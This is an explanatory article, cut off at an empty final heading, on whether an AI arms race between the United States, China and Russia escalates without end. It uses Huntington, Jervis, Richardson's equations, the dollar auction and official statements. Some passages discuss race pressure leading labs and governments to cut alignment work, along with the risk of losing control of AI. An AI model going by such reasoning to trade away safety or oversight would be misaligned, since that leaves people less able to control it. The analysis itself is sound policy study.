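# AI arms races between major powers: why competition for relative advantage tends to escalate

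## What an arms race is, and what it means for one to have no end point

An arms race is a peacetime build-up in which two rivals each add or improve weapons in response to the other. The best-known cases are the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Since the mid-2010s, many analysts have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to the rivalry between the United States and China. Analysts disagree about whether the term fits and where the rivalry leads. One view is that a contest to stay ahead has no natural end point, so each gain prompts another and ethical limits give way.

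### Absolute and relative goals

In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states" or coalitions, arising from conflicting aims or mutual fear. By this definition, a build-up counts only if it responds to a rival. Governments may also buy ships to support their shipyards, or because they think they need them regardless of what other states do. Huntington thought the US Navy grew for such reasons in the 1880s and 1890s, so he did not count its growth as part of an arms race. He also thought it was a mistake to speak of a "general" race among many powers, because what looks like one is usually a set of separate rivalries between pairs. By this standard, describing three powers as being in an AI arms race requires showing that the two sides in each pair are responding to each other.

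His most useful distinction is between absolute goals, where a state wants a certain force whatever its rivals have, and relative goals, where the force it wants depends on theirs. For example, someone who wants a car with room for five can buy one and stop. Someone who wants to be in the heavier car in any collision has to watch what the neighbours drive, and if the neighbours think the same way, the whole street ends up in heavier cars with nobody any safer. Britain once had both kinds of goal for its navy, setting the number of battleships by its rivals' fleets and the number of cruisers by the needs of a scattered empire.

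Huntington reasoned that arms races would be impossible if every state had absolute goals. Even one state that held firmly to an absolute goal would prevent a full-scale race, because its rival would be chasing a fixed number. He doubted that great powers could hold to such goals for long. Germany, for example, meant its Army Law of 1893 to create a force that no other power could surpass, and then turned to its navy. In 1911 its leaders suddenly noticed that France and Russia had overtaken them on land.

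Two powers can pursue relative goals without racing endlessly. From the middle of the eighteenth century to the 1840s, the French navy was roughly two-thirds the size of the British, and both governments accepted that. In Huntington's account, a race starts when the two sides want incompatible ratios. Suppose Britain wants at least *r* battleships for every German one, and Germany wants at least *s* for every British one. Both can get what they want only if *r* × *s* is 1 or less. If Britain wants 1.6 and Germany is content with 0.6, the product is 0.96 and both can stop building. Something close to this happened after 1912, when Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German naval office, accepted a British lead of 16 to 10. If Germany insists on parity, the product is 1.6 and no number of ships satisfies both. The same is true whenever each side wants to be ahead, because *r* and *s* are then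 both above 1.

An arms race has no end point when no level of armament would give both sides what they want. A sprint does have an end point, because the finish line stays in place however fast the runners go. The race to the Moon had one too, and it ended when American astronauts landed there in 1969. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), contrasts that "flag-on-the-Moon moment" with military AI, where capabilities accumulate and no particular one completes the task.

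A race without an end point can still stop. Huntington, who listed thirteen arms races since 1840, named three ways one can end: war, an agreement, or one side's acceptance that it has lost. He compared a race in numbers to a "marathon of undetermined distance", and a race in quality, in which each new weapon makes the old ones obsolete, to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. With fast enough innovation, races in quality are "always beginning, never ending". AI involves both kinds of race, since countries compete on the quality of their models and on the number of chips and power stations behind them.

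### Two senses of escalation

"Escalation" can mean that an arms race becomes faster, more expensive or more dangerous, or that the rivals go to war. An arms race can escalate without leading to war, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union enlarged and improved their nuclear arsenals for decades without fighting each other directly. Huntington asked when arms races lead to war and when they take its place.

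Spending is an unreliable measure of how intense an arms race is. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship built around heavy guns alone, which made every earlier battleship second-rate and gave Germany a chance to compete again from a nearly equal position. The naval race became much more intense, but by Huntington's figures, British naval spending fell from about £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09.

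### The security dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

Two states can drift into an arms race that neither wanted. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traces this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. The dilemma has no close match in domestic life, where a nervous householder can put bars on the windows and only burglars have reason to object.

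Jervis's main example is naval. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The Germans thought the Royal Navy could hold their trade and colonies hostage. Jervis judged the British complaint half right, because the German navy really was an instrument against Britain. Real cases tend to mix fear and ambition in this way, so it is hard to tell afterwards how much of a race was due to misunderstanding.

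Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when a state would suffer most from holding back while its rival did not. A state that can survive a period of inferiority can wait and see. In the American debate of 1949–50 over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Much of the present argument about AI is over the same question of whether a country would be safe if its rival took the lead.

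Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the structure plain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people), treats a state's security as its own capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a weight, ψ:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

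This formula expresses a relative goal. The table assumes that ψ is 1, that racing adds 10 to a state's capability, and that the expense and danger of racing subtract 3 from the racer's result. These numbers are invented, but any with the same ordering would work. In each cell, the first figure is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 7 |
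| **A races** | 7, −10 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A gets 7 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A loses 3 by racing and 10 by holding back. So A does better by racing in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and lose 3, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other.

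In this example, the dilemma appears only when ψ, the weight each side gives to the other's capability, rises above 0.7. If ψ were 0, each side would ignore the other's capability, and both would have a net gain of 7 from racing. Whether a race is a trap therefore depends heavily on how much governments care about their rank compared with what they can do, which is an empirical question.

Small changes in the other payoffs matter just as much. Suppose that racing alone brought a state −1 instead of 7, perhaps because the technology is dangerous even to a winner. The result would be a trust game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. Jervis used an older version, Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together eat well but any one of them may run off after a rabbit. The obstacle to cooperation in a trust game is fear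 of the other side's choice, which reassurance can remove. Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a player who is certain that the other will hold back has even more to gain by racing. Jervis added that expecting to play repeatedly changes this, because each side then has future cooperation to lose.

Governments do not always consider every combination of their own and their rival's choices. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer favoured building after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did.

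### Who competes, and over what

The United States and China are at the forefront of AI, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, so the two may not be running the same race. Russia is a weaker third competitor, involved mainly through weapons. In November 2026 Russia and the United States, both major arms producers, looked set to oppose talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons, Le Poidevin reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Both sides in the war in Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human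 permission, according to Arbel and Tokson.

The powers compete over weapons and the software that picks their targets. They also compete over cyber operations, where AI can help defend networks or break into them, including the networks commanders use to control their forces. A third area is general AI models, which write text and code and can be used for civilian or military work. The two leaders in this area, the United States and China, are close. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the difference between their best models as 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Private investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures exclude state money.

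AI models depend on chips and electricity. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to *Research and Development*, from Stanford's institute for AI. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so the contest depends on an island whose status China disputes. The world's AI data centres can draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State at its peak, according to the United Nations University. China leads in energy infrastructure.

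These contests need to be treated separately. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomous weapons and the safety of the most advanced models are different problems. Huntington observed that rivals usually concentrate on the form of force they consider decisive, as Britain and Germany did with battleships. There is no agreement on what is decisive in AI.

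It is also hard to tell who is ahead. A government with a relative goal has to estimate its rival's strength, and such estimates have been wrong even for soldiers. In 1914 the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. AI is harder to count than soldiers, planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe present measures of its capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments that each want a small lead may therefore both conclude that they are behind.

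### Five positions

Some argue that the race escalates because a contest to be ahead has no level at which both sides can rest, and that when one power drops an ethical limit, the others come under pressure to drop it too. Others, including many American officials, argue that the race must be run because rivals will build these systems anyway and restraint would only give them the lead. Others deny that this is an arms race at all. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that military competition in AI does not meet the traditional definition. A fourth view is that the race does have an end point, because the first state to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals for good. A fifth is that holding back can serve each side's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap*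 (2024), by Katzke and Futerman, argues that this is so because the race to superintelligence is a trust game, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) raises the possibility that self-interest could bring states to a moratorium.

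## The case that competition for relative advantage escalates

The argument that an AI race has no natural end assumes that each government sets its goals relative to the other's capabilities, so whenever one side builds, the other's target rises. How far the build-up goes depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other and how much its own costs restrain it. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson expressed these two forces in a pair of equations about a century ago, and much of the mathematical work on arms races still starts from them.

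### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a Quaker who worked on the mathematics of weather and turbulence. While serving in the Friends Ambulance Unit during the First World War, he began trying to describe the causes of war in equations. Few people saw the importance of this work until two books of it appeared in 1960, after his death, according to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. The arms race model has one equation for each country:

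dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

*x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which *x* changes. The term *ky* is country A's reaction to B's arms. If *k* is 0.5 and B has 100 units, this term alone makes A add 50 units a year. The term −*ax* slows A's buildup in proportion to the arms A already has, an effect Richardson attributed to fatigue and the expense of upkeep. The last term, *g*, is A's grievance against B, which doesn't depend on either side's arms and is negative if A is content. The second equation does the same for B, with *l*, *b* and *h*.

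Some governments have openly followed rules like this. Smith gives the example of Britain before the First World War, which aimed for a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined.

The two countries stop building when the terms in each equation cancel out, which happens when A's level is (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*) and B's is the matching expression. They move towards that point only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that their drag outweighs their reactions to each other. To see why, suppose that B is at rest and adds one extra unit. A responds until the extra drag offsets the extra reaction, which takes *k*/*a* units. B then adds *l*/*b* units for each of those, so its original unit has led it to add another *kl*/*ab* units. If that figure is 0.8, the later rounds are 0.64, 0.51 and so on, and they add up to a finite total. If it is 1.2, every round is bigger than the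 last and the build-up doesn't settle.

The formal derivation leads to the same place. Let *X* and *Y* be the distances of the two countries from the resting point. The grievances then drop out, and eliminating *Y* leaves a single equation:

X″ + (a + b)X′ + (ab − kl)X = 0

Its solutions change over time as e^(λt), where λ takes two values:

λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))]

If *ab* is greater than *kl*, the square root is smaller than *a* + *b*, so both values are negative and the distance shrinks toward zero. If *kl* is greater, one value is positive and the distance grows exponentially.

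The grievances *g* and *h* do not appear in this condition, so they affect the level at which a stable build-up settles but not whether it is stable. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, shows that as a result, two countries that are content with each other, so that *g* and *h* are both negative, can still race if they react strongly enough and their arms have passed a certain level. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions was defensiveness.

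Below that level, the same equations lead to disarmament. Richardson subtracted trade from defence spending, so his measure of arms could fall below zero and the spiral could continue into closer cooperation. He estimated that goodwill between the two European alliances before 1914 could have offset about £195 million of defence spending a year. Their four main members spent £199 million in 1909, just above the tipping point, and £289 million in 1913. These figures fit his account but don't prove it, because spending can also grow like this for purely domestic reasons.

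### Fixed leads, proportional leads and absolute goals

In these equations, each country reacts to the size of its rival's arsenal. A country with a relative goal reacts to the gap between its rival's arsenal and its own, and the kind of lead it wants matters a great deal. The following examples use invented numbers. In each, two countries start with 100 units apiece and make up half of any shortfall within a year.

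Suppose two powers, A and B, both start at 100 and each wants to lead by 10. Each aims for 110 and adds 5 in the first year. Both are then at 105, so each aims for 115 and adds another 5. They keep growing by 5 a year forever, and neither ever leads. If B instead accepts trailing by 10, it has no reason to build, and A climbs towards 110 and stops.

A partial concession slows the buildup but does not stop it. Suppose A still wants to lead by 10, while B will accept trailing by at most 4. A ends up ahead by 7, which leaves each side 3 short of its aim, and both keep adding 1.5 a year indefinitely. With fixed leads, growth stops only if the lead one side wants is no larger than the lead the other will accept.

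Now suppose each wants 1.1 times the other's level. The first year is the same, because 1.1 times 100 is 110 and half the shortfall is 5. In the second year, each aims for 115.5 and adds 5.25. The shortfall grows with the arsenals, so both arsenals grow by 5% a year and double in about 14 years.

If each country instead has an absolute goal of 150 units, whatever the other has, both get most of the way there in two years and then stop. Huntington argued that one country with an absolute goal is enough to end the race. If A wants 150 units and B wants to lead by 10, B stops at 160.

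| Each country's aim | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 10 | Year 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more than its rival | 100 | 105 | 110 | 150 | 240 |
| 1.1 times its rival's level | 100 | 105 | 110 | 163 | 392 |
| 150, whatever its rival has | 100 | 125 | 138 | 150 | 150 |

These examples leave out the cost of arms. In the second case, where each country wants 1.1 times the other's level, we can add a constant grievance of 5 and a cost term of 0.1, meaning that every 100 units a country holds reduce its yearly building by 10. At 100 units each, the wish for a lead adds 5 a year, the grievance adds another 5, and the cost takes away 10, so both countries stay at 100. If they had started at 50, they would have climbed towards 100, reaching about 70 after ten years, and if they had started at 200, they would have come down towards it. At 100, each would still like to have 110, but the cost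 keeps it from building more.

Richardson's condition for stability, that *ab* exceed *kl*, explains the difference. Without the cost term, A's equation is dx/dt = 0.55y − 0.5x, so *kl* is 0.3025 and *ab* is 0.25. The cost term raises *a* and *b* to 0.6, so *ab* becomes 0.36 and the race is stable.

The cost needed to stop the race depends on the goal. When both sides want a fixed lead, any cost will eventually stop them, because the incentive to build stays the same while the burden of the arsenal keeps growing. Richardson tried a version in which countries react to the gap, and found that it always settled once arms had a cost. According to the lecture notes, he took this as a sign that rivalry alone could not explain arms races, since arms races do occur. When both sides want a proportional lead, the incentive to build grows with the arsenals, and the cost has to be large enough to outweigh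 it. In the example, the threshold for stopping the race is a cost term of 0.05.

A contest for relative advantage can end, but it won't if the sides want incompatible leads and the cost of building is too low to stop them. Anyone who thinks the AI race will escalate indefinitely must believe that both conditions hold.

### Bidding for a dollar

Even very large costs might fail to restrain governments. Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction for a dollar bill in which the highest bidder pays and gets the dollar, but the second-highest bidder also pays and gets nothing. Shubik found parties a good place to play, "when spirits are high and the propensity to calculate does not settle in" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011).

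Bidding usually comes down to two people. Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, identifies two turning points. At the first, one player has bid 50 cents and the other 45. The second player will lose 45 cents by dropping out but could gain 45 by bidding 55 and winning, so the bidding continues, and from here the auctioneer makes a profit. At the second, the leading bid is a dollar and the other player has bid 95 cents. That player will lose 95 cents by dropping out but only 5 by bidding $1.05 and winning. The bids go past a dollar, and both players are now trying to limit their losses.

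Bidders lose their earlier bids whether they continue or drop out, so those bids are irrelevant to the next decision. A bidder should raise if the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the increase in the bid. With a prize of $1 and an increase of 10 cents, a chance of just over 10% is enough, whether the bidding has reached $1 or $20. Similarly, a government that considers only whether next year's increase is worth making may decide every year that it is.

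People behaved this way in experiments by A. I. Teger, which Costanza describes. Those who bid more than a dollar included students, department heads and game theory experts. As the bidding went on, their motives changed from making money to saving face, getting their money back or punishing the other player. Each tended to think the other must be crazy to continue, without noticing that both were under the same pressures. Classes of trainee military officers cheered the bidders on and asked to play again.

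Costanza thought that the nuclear race worked the same way, with the United States and the Soviet Union bidding much more for security and world domination than these were worth. He admitted that nobody knows the value of such a prize or the full cost of the bids, but he expected the uncertainty to make the trap worse. A more serious problem for the analogy is that the losing bidder in the auction gets nothing for the money, while a country that drops out of an arms race keeps its weapons, which may be enough to deter an attack. The same goes for AI, because second-best models still work. The auction is a good analogy for the AI race only if coming second is worth almost nothing.

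Perfectly rational players would also avoid the worst of the escalation. In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, O'Neill (1986) reasoned backwards to find how they would bid in five-cent steps if each had a fixed sum, such as $2.50. A player who has already bid $1.55 would gladly jump to $2.50, paying 95 cents more to win a dollar, so a rival with a much lower bid should give up. By the same logic, a player who has bid 60 cents would gladly jump to $1.55. The first player should therefore open at 60 cents, and the second should not bid at all. A known limit on resources gives players an end point to reason back from, which can prevent escalation provided that both can see the limit and trust each other to reason this far.

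Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, studied the game in its original form and proved that, on average, rational players never pay the auctioneer more than the prize is worth, contrary to what Shubik had supposed. Runaway bidding therefore requires some failure of foresight, but two rational players can still bid away everything they stood to gain.

### What AI may add to the spiral

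Several features of AI could strengthen the reactions in Richardson's equations or weaken the drag. One is that AI is hard to count. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says this is because progress in AI lies in data, private code and clusters of chips. She argues that when states can't tell what a rival has or what it is for, they assume the worst and build more.

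The earlier examples give an idea of how much this could matter. If two governments want only parity, their goals are compatible and both could stop at any level. But if each overestimates the other by 10%, each will aim at 1.1 times the other's true level, and their arsenals will double every 14 years. A race can therefore continue indefinitely even though neither side wants to be ahead. Poor information alone would not cause this, because if one side guesses 10% too high and the other 10% too low, the errors roughly cancel out. The argument depends on both sides overestimating, so it matters whether governments really do assume the worst.

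Kreps concludes from this that reaching artificial general intelligence quickly, and openly enough for governments to follow each other's progress, might be safer than a long wait, because she thinks the murky period before it arrives is the most dangerous. Observers can track computing power and electricity use without inspecting any code, so AI is easier to monitor than it first seems. But she concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides could be left at a disadvantage. It's hard to see why racing governments would choose to be open.

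Civilian and military AI also overlap. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues that software for managing supply chains can also coordinate swarms of drones. A state can pass off military work as civilian, and any inspection thorough enough to catch it would expose industrial and military secrets. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that the most advanced systems are developed in commercial cloud services, where outsiders find them very hard to monitor. A cautious rival may therefore react to a country's entire AI industry, including the parts unrelated to weapons.

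The overlap probably also weakens the drag. Missiles are an expense for as long as a country keeps them, but a data centre can earn money by serving businesses and still be available to the army. That income shrinks the cost term that stopped the race in the example, and might change its sign. But companies build data centres to make money whatever the rival country does, and that growth isn't part of an arms race by Huntington's definition.

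*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that AI could progress so fast that a lead of several months would bring a massive strategic advantage, and that this could tempt the side that is behind to attack its rival's AI infrastructure. Faster reactions also speed up the spiral. In the example with the proportional lead, countries that made up half of their shortfall every month instead of every year would double their arsenals in about 14 months.

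Rendall and colleagues describe a possible self-reinforcing cycle in which AI speeds up AI research, and they think the heavy use of AI in programming may be an early stage of it. Richardson's equations assume instead that a large arsenal makes further growth harder. Smith reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that technologies with increasing returns, where each addition makes the next one easier, should mean the end of Richardson's way of modelling races. Such technologies strengthen whoever is already ahead, and the weaker side may do better to switch to another weapon than to keep chasing. Increasing returns could therefore make the race much faster and also end it.

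### Why the pressure falls on safety

A government can develop AI faster by spending more or by cutting whatever slows it down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies this to alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. The paper measures a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, and it assumes that alignment work slows the growth of capability. Under these assumptions, a country that pauses to make its systems safer falls behind if its rival keeps going, so both do as little alignment work as they can. The result is less safety than the two would choose together.

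Suppose, for example, that a country's capability grows by 10 a year with minimal safety work and by 7 with careful work. Cutting back on safety work makes a country 3 better off whatever its rival does. If ψ is 1 and both cut back, each gains 10 from its own progress and loses 10 from its rival's, for a total of 0. If both had been careful, each would have gained 7 and lost 7, also for a total of 0, so both gave up safety for no gain.

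The conclusion depends heavily on the formula having no term for the harm that unsafe AI could do, so anything that slows a country down counts as a pure loss. If a government expected careless work to do it more than 3 a year in harm, it would have no reason to cut back on safety, even if its rival did. The paper's answer is that the risk of strategic defeat is immediate, while the risk of losing control of AI lies in the future. Governments may well think this way, but that is an assumption about their psychology, and models of racing that do include the danger give more varied results. Safety work also may not always slow a country down, since an army has little use for a system it can't rely on.

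Some evidence of this pressure comes from AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. These are reaction rules like Richardson's, except that they govern safeguards instead of weapons. Brundage also notes that companies once held finished models back for months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. The same rules may not hold between states, because companies can go bankrupt if they lose customers, while great powers can wait longer.

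### States that stop to think

Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not consider them a law of nature. The countries in them have no budgets or elections and make no choices, such as whether to attack or negotiate. They keep reacting in the same way, even when the result is plainly ruinous.

The equations also don't specify what their variables measure. Smith points out that *x* and *y* could be spending, warships, missile accuracy or even hostility. The coefficient *a* could stand for fatigue, bureaucratic slowness or, as in the examples above, the speed at which a country approaches its target. This makes the model easy to apply but hard to refute. Nobody can look up the values of *k* and *a* for American and Chinese AI and check which side of the line they fall on. Later versions add more realistic features, such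 as the time lags and propaganda in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026), but the added terms mean there are more numbers to estimate.

A third country makes stability harder. As Smith notes, each pair among three countries can be stable while the three together are not. Suppose every country has a drag of 0.6 and reacts to each rival with a coefficient of 0.4. The arsenals of any two alone would level off, because 0.4 is less than 0.6. With all three, each country reacts to two rivals, for a total of 0.8, which is more than 0.6, so their arsenals grow without limit. The United States, China and Russia might therefore race even if no two of them would race alone, but only if Russia's AI is strong enough for the others to react to it.

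Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, modeled two equal states that think ahead. In each period, they decide whether to add a unit of arms and whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If both have *n* units and one secretly adds another, it can win only if *n* + 1 is at least *m* × *n*. Once *n* is greater than 1/(*m* − 1), one extra unit is not enough to win, and neither state has any reason to keep building.

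In Fearon's model, states build up to the lowest safe level and stop there if they are patient enough and value conquest enough relative to the cost of arms. They stop after one unit each if an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, after two if it needs twice the strength, and after eleven if it needs a 10% advantage. They build in every period forever only if the slightest lead is enough to win. In a fuller version of the model, the safe level is higher when states are worse at detecting a rival's sudden build-up, and software build-ups are hard to detect.

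The states in Fearon's model want to avoid defeat and care about their rival's strength as much as those in Richardson's, but they usually stop building up arms because a small lead is usually useless to an attacker. The argument that AI competition will escalate endlessly is therefore much stronger if a lead of a few months could decide a conflict, or if governments believe it could. If a modest lead in AI gives no safe way to attack a nuclear-armed country, both sides could stop at some level, even though each would still prefer to be ahead.

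## The case that the race must be run

Many officials accept that an AI race is risky but still favour running it, because they think losing would be worse. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump a day later whether it should, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

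The argument for racing has three premises:

1. The rival will build powerful AI whatever one's own country does.
2. Powerful AI brings military and economic power.
3. A hostile country with that power would use it against others.

If all three are true, a country that holds back alone makes nobody safer and only shifts the balance of power towards its rival.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If B is certain to race, A does better by racing too, in both a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the expense and danger of racing aren't too great. If they came to more than 10, instead of the 3 in the earlier table, A should hold back even then.

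### The American documents

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", begins with Trump's statement that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is a relative goal, and no rival that also wants to lead could accept it. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, compared the contest to the space race and argued that the country that builds the biggest AI industry will set the world's AI standards and gain wealth and military strength.

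Most of the plan is about cutting regulation, building data centres faster and selling American AI to allies. It also recommends that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies keep comparing their own use of AI with that of competitors and adversaries, and adapt their programmes to the results. This is close to the kind of reaction rule Richardson put into equations.

The same White House plan concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes them hard to use where lives are at stake, and it recommends a military research programme on understanding and controlling them. It also holds that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt AI" to stay pre-eminent, so on this view safety research is one way to win the race.

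Six months later the tone was harsher. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, by then calling itself the Department of War, issued a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. It described military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. One of the seven projects he launched aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". He also ordered that AI service contracts allow "any lawful use", a term central to the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic.

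The most quoted line of the memorandum is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth made the same argument in a speech three days later, contrasting the risks "of moving too slowly" with the "impacts" of imperfect alignment, according to the Department of War's official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*.

He did not estimate either risk or explain what he meant by imperfect alignment. If he meant software that sometimes misreads an order, the claim is plausible, since armies have often gone to war with faulty equipment because they would otherwise have had none. If he meant AI that its operators could lose control of, the claim is much harder to defend, because losing control could do more harm than falling behind. The memorandum requires monthly reports on how fast the department deploys AI but none on how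 often the systems fail, so his staff will learn much more about the pace of deployment than about the risks of imperfect alignment.

Democrats have made the case too. Arbel and Tokson quote Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, warning that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a congressional hearing in June 2026, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead.

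Technology companies stand to gain from this argument. The AI Now Institute's critical timeline, *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, lists cases from 2017 to 2023 in which executives and their allies used it against privacy rules and antitrust law. In 2021, for example, twelve former security officials warned that breaking up the big technology firms would help China, and their ties to those firms soon emerged. People who stand to gain from an argument can still be right, and one forecast in the timeline was partly right. In 2017 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and be "better than us" by 2025. The gap did narrow, but in 2026 Stanford's AI Index still ranked the best American model slightly ahead.

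### The Chinese and Russian cases

China's government has also said that it must not fall behind in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's 2019 defence white paper warned that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", that the country risked technological surprise, and that its army still lagged far behind the world's leading forces. Chinese strategists call the remedy "intelligentization", which means building AI into weapons, command and logistics, much as earlier reforms brought in engines and then computer networks. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that the army should speed up its work on unmanned and intelligent combat.

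Beijing's public position is that nobody should monopolize AI leadership. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed technological monopolies and exclusive blocs that keep other countries from developing AI. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, was blunter in 2026, saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He pointed to China's hold over rare earths, minerals that many advanced weapons depend on, as a means of preventing it (ChinaTechNews, *AI becomes the new arms race*, 2026). Gao does not speak for the government, but his remark fits its stated policy.

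Denying others dominance is a more modest aim than seeking it. If China wanted only parity, it could accept any rival that wanted the same, but not the dominance the American plan aims for, just as a Germany set on parity could not have accepted a British lead in battleships. It is unclear whether China would settle for parity, since its own target is to be the main centre for AI by 2030.

Russia's best-known statement is Vladimir Putin's remark to students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He went on to call a monopoly undesirable and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it led, though people seldom quote that part. In 2023 he called the dominance of foreign AI systems in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, and a few months later approved a revised national AI strategy to 2030. Russia has little prospect of leading, so it argues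 for competing mainly to avoid depending on those who do.

### How arming could prevent a war

All these statements rest on the idea that weakness invites attack. In *War Sec Pete Hegseth previews national defense strategy*, Emmons summed up Hegseth's plan for the arms industry as making the United States so formidable that nobody would dare fight it. Political scientists call this the deterrence model.

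Suppose an aggressor would gain 100 by winning a war and lose 50 by failing. It should attack if its chance of success is above one in three. If the defender has fallen behind and the chance is 40%, the aggressor would gain 10 on average, so it attacks. If the defender builds up until the chance is 25%, the aggressor would lose 12.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. The defender's new weapons have then prevented a war without anyone firing them, though a critic may think they were a waste because nothing happened.

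The model applies only if the aggressor can judge its rival's strength. Software is harder to see than battleships, and a government that shows off its best AI to deter a rival also helps the rival copy it. The lead must also change an attacker's odds in a war. Nuclear weapons already make attacking any of the three powers extremely risky. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear state, because many Chinese systems, for instance, are not on any network that an attacker could enter. If they are right, falling somewhat behind would not invite an attack on the country itself, though it might still matter in a fight over Taiwan or in cyber operations.

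In a 1976 book, Robert Jervis contrasted the deterrence model with a "spiral model", in which the other side is frightened and every attempt to deter it frightens it more. Europe in the 1930s, when concessions encouraged Hitler, is the usual example of the deterrence model, and Europe before 1914 is the usual example of the spiral model. The two models recommend opposite policies, and which one applies depends on what the rival wants and how it responds to restraint.

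### Whether rivals return restraint

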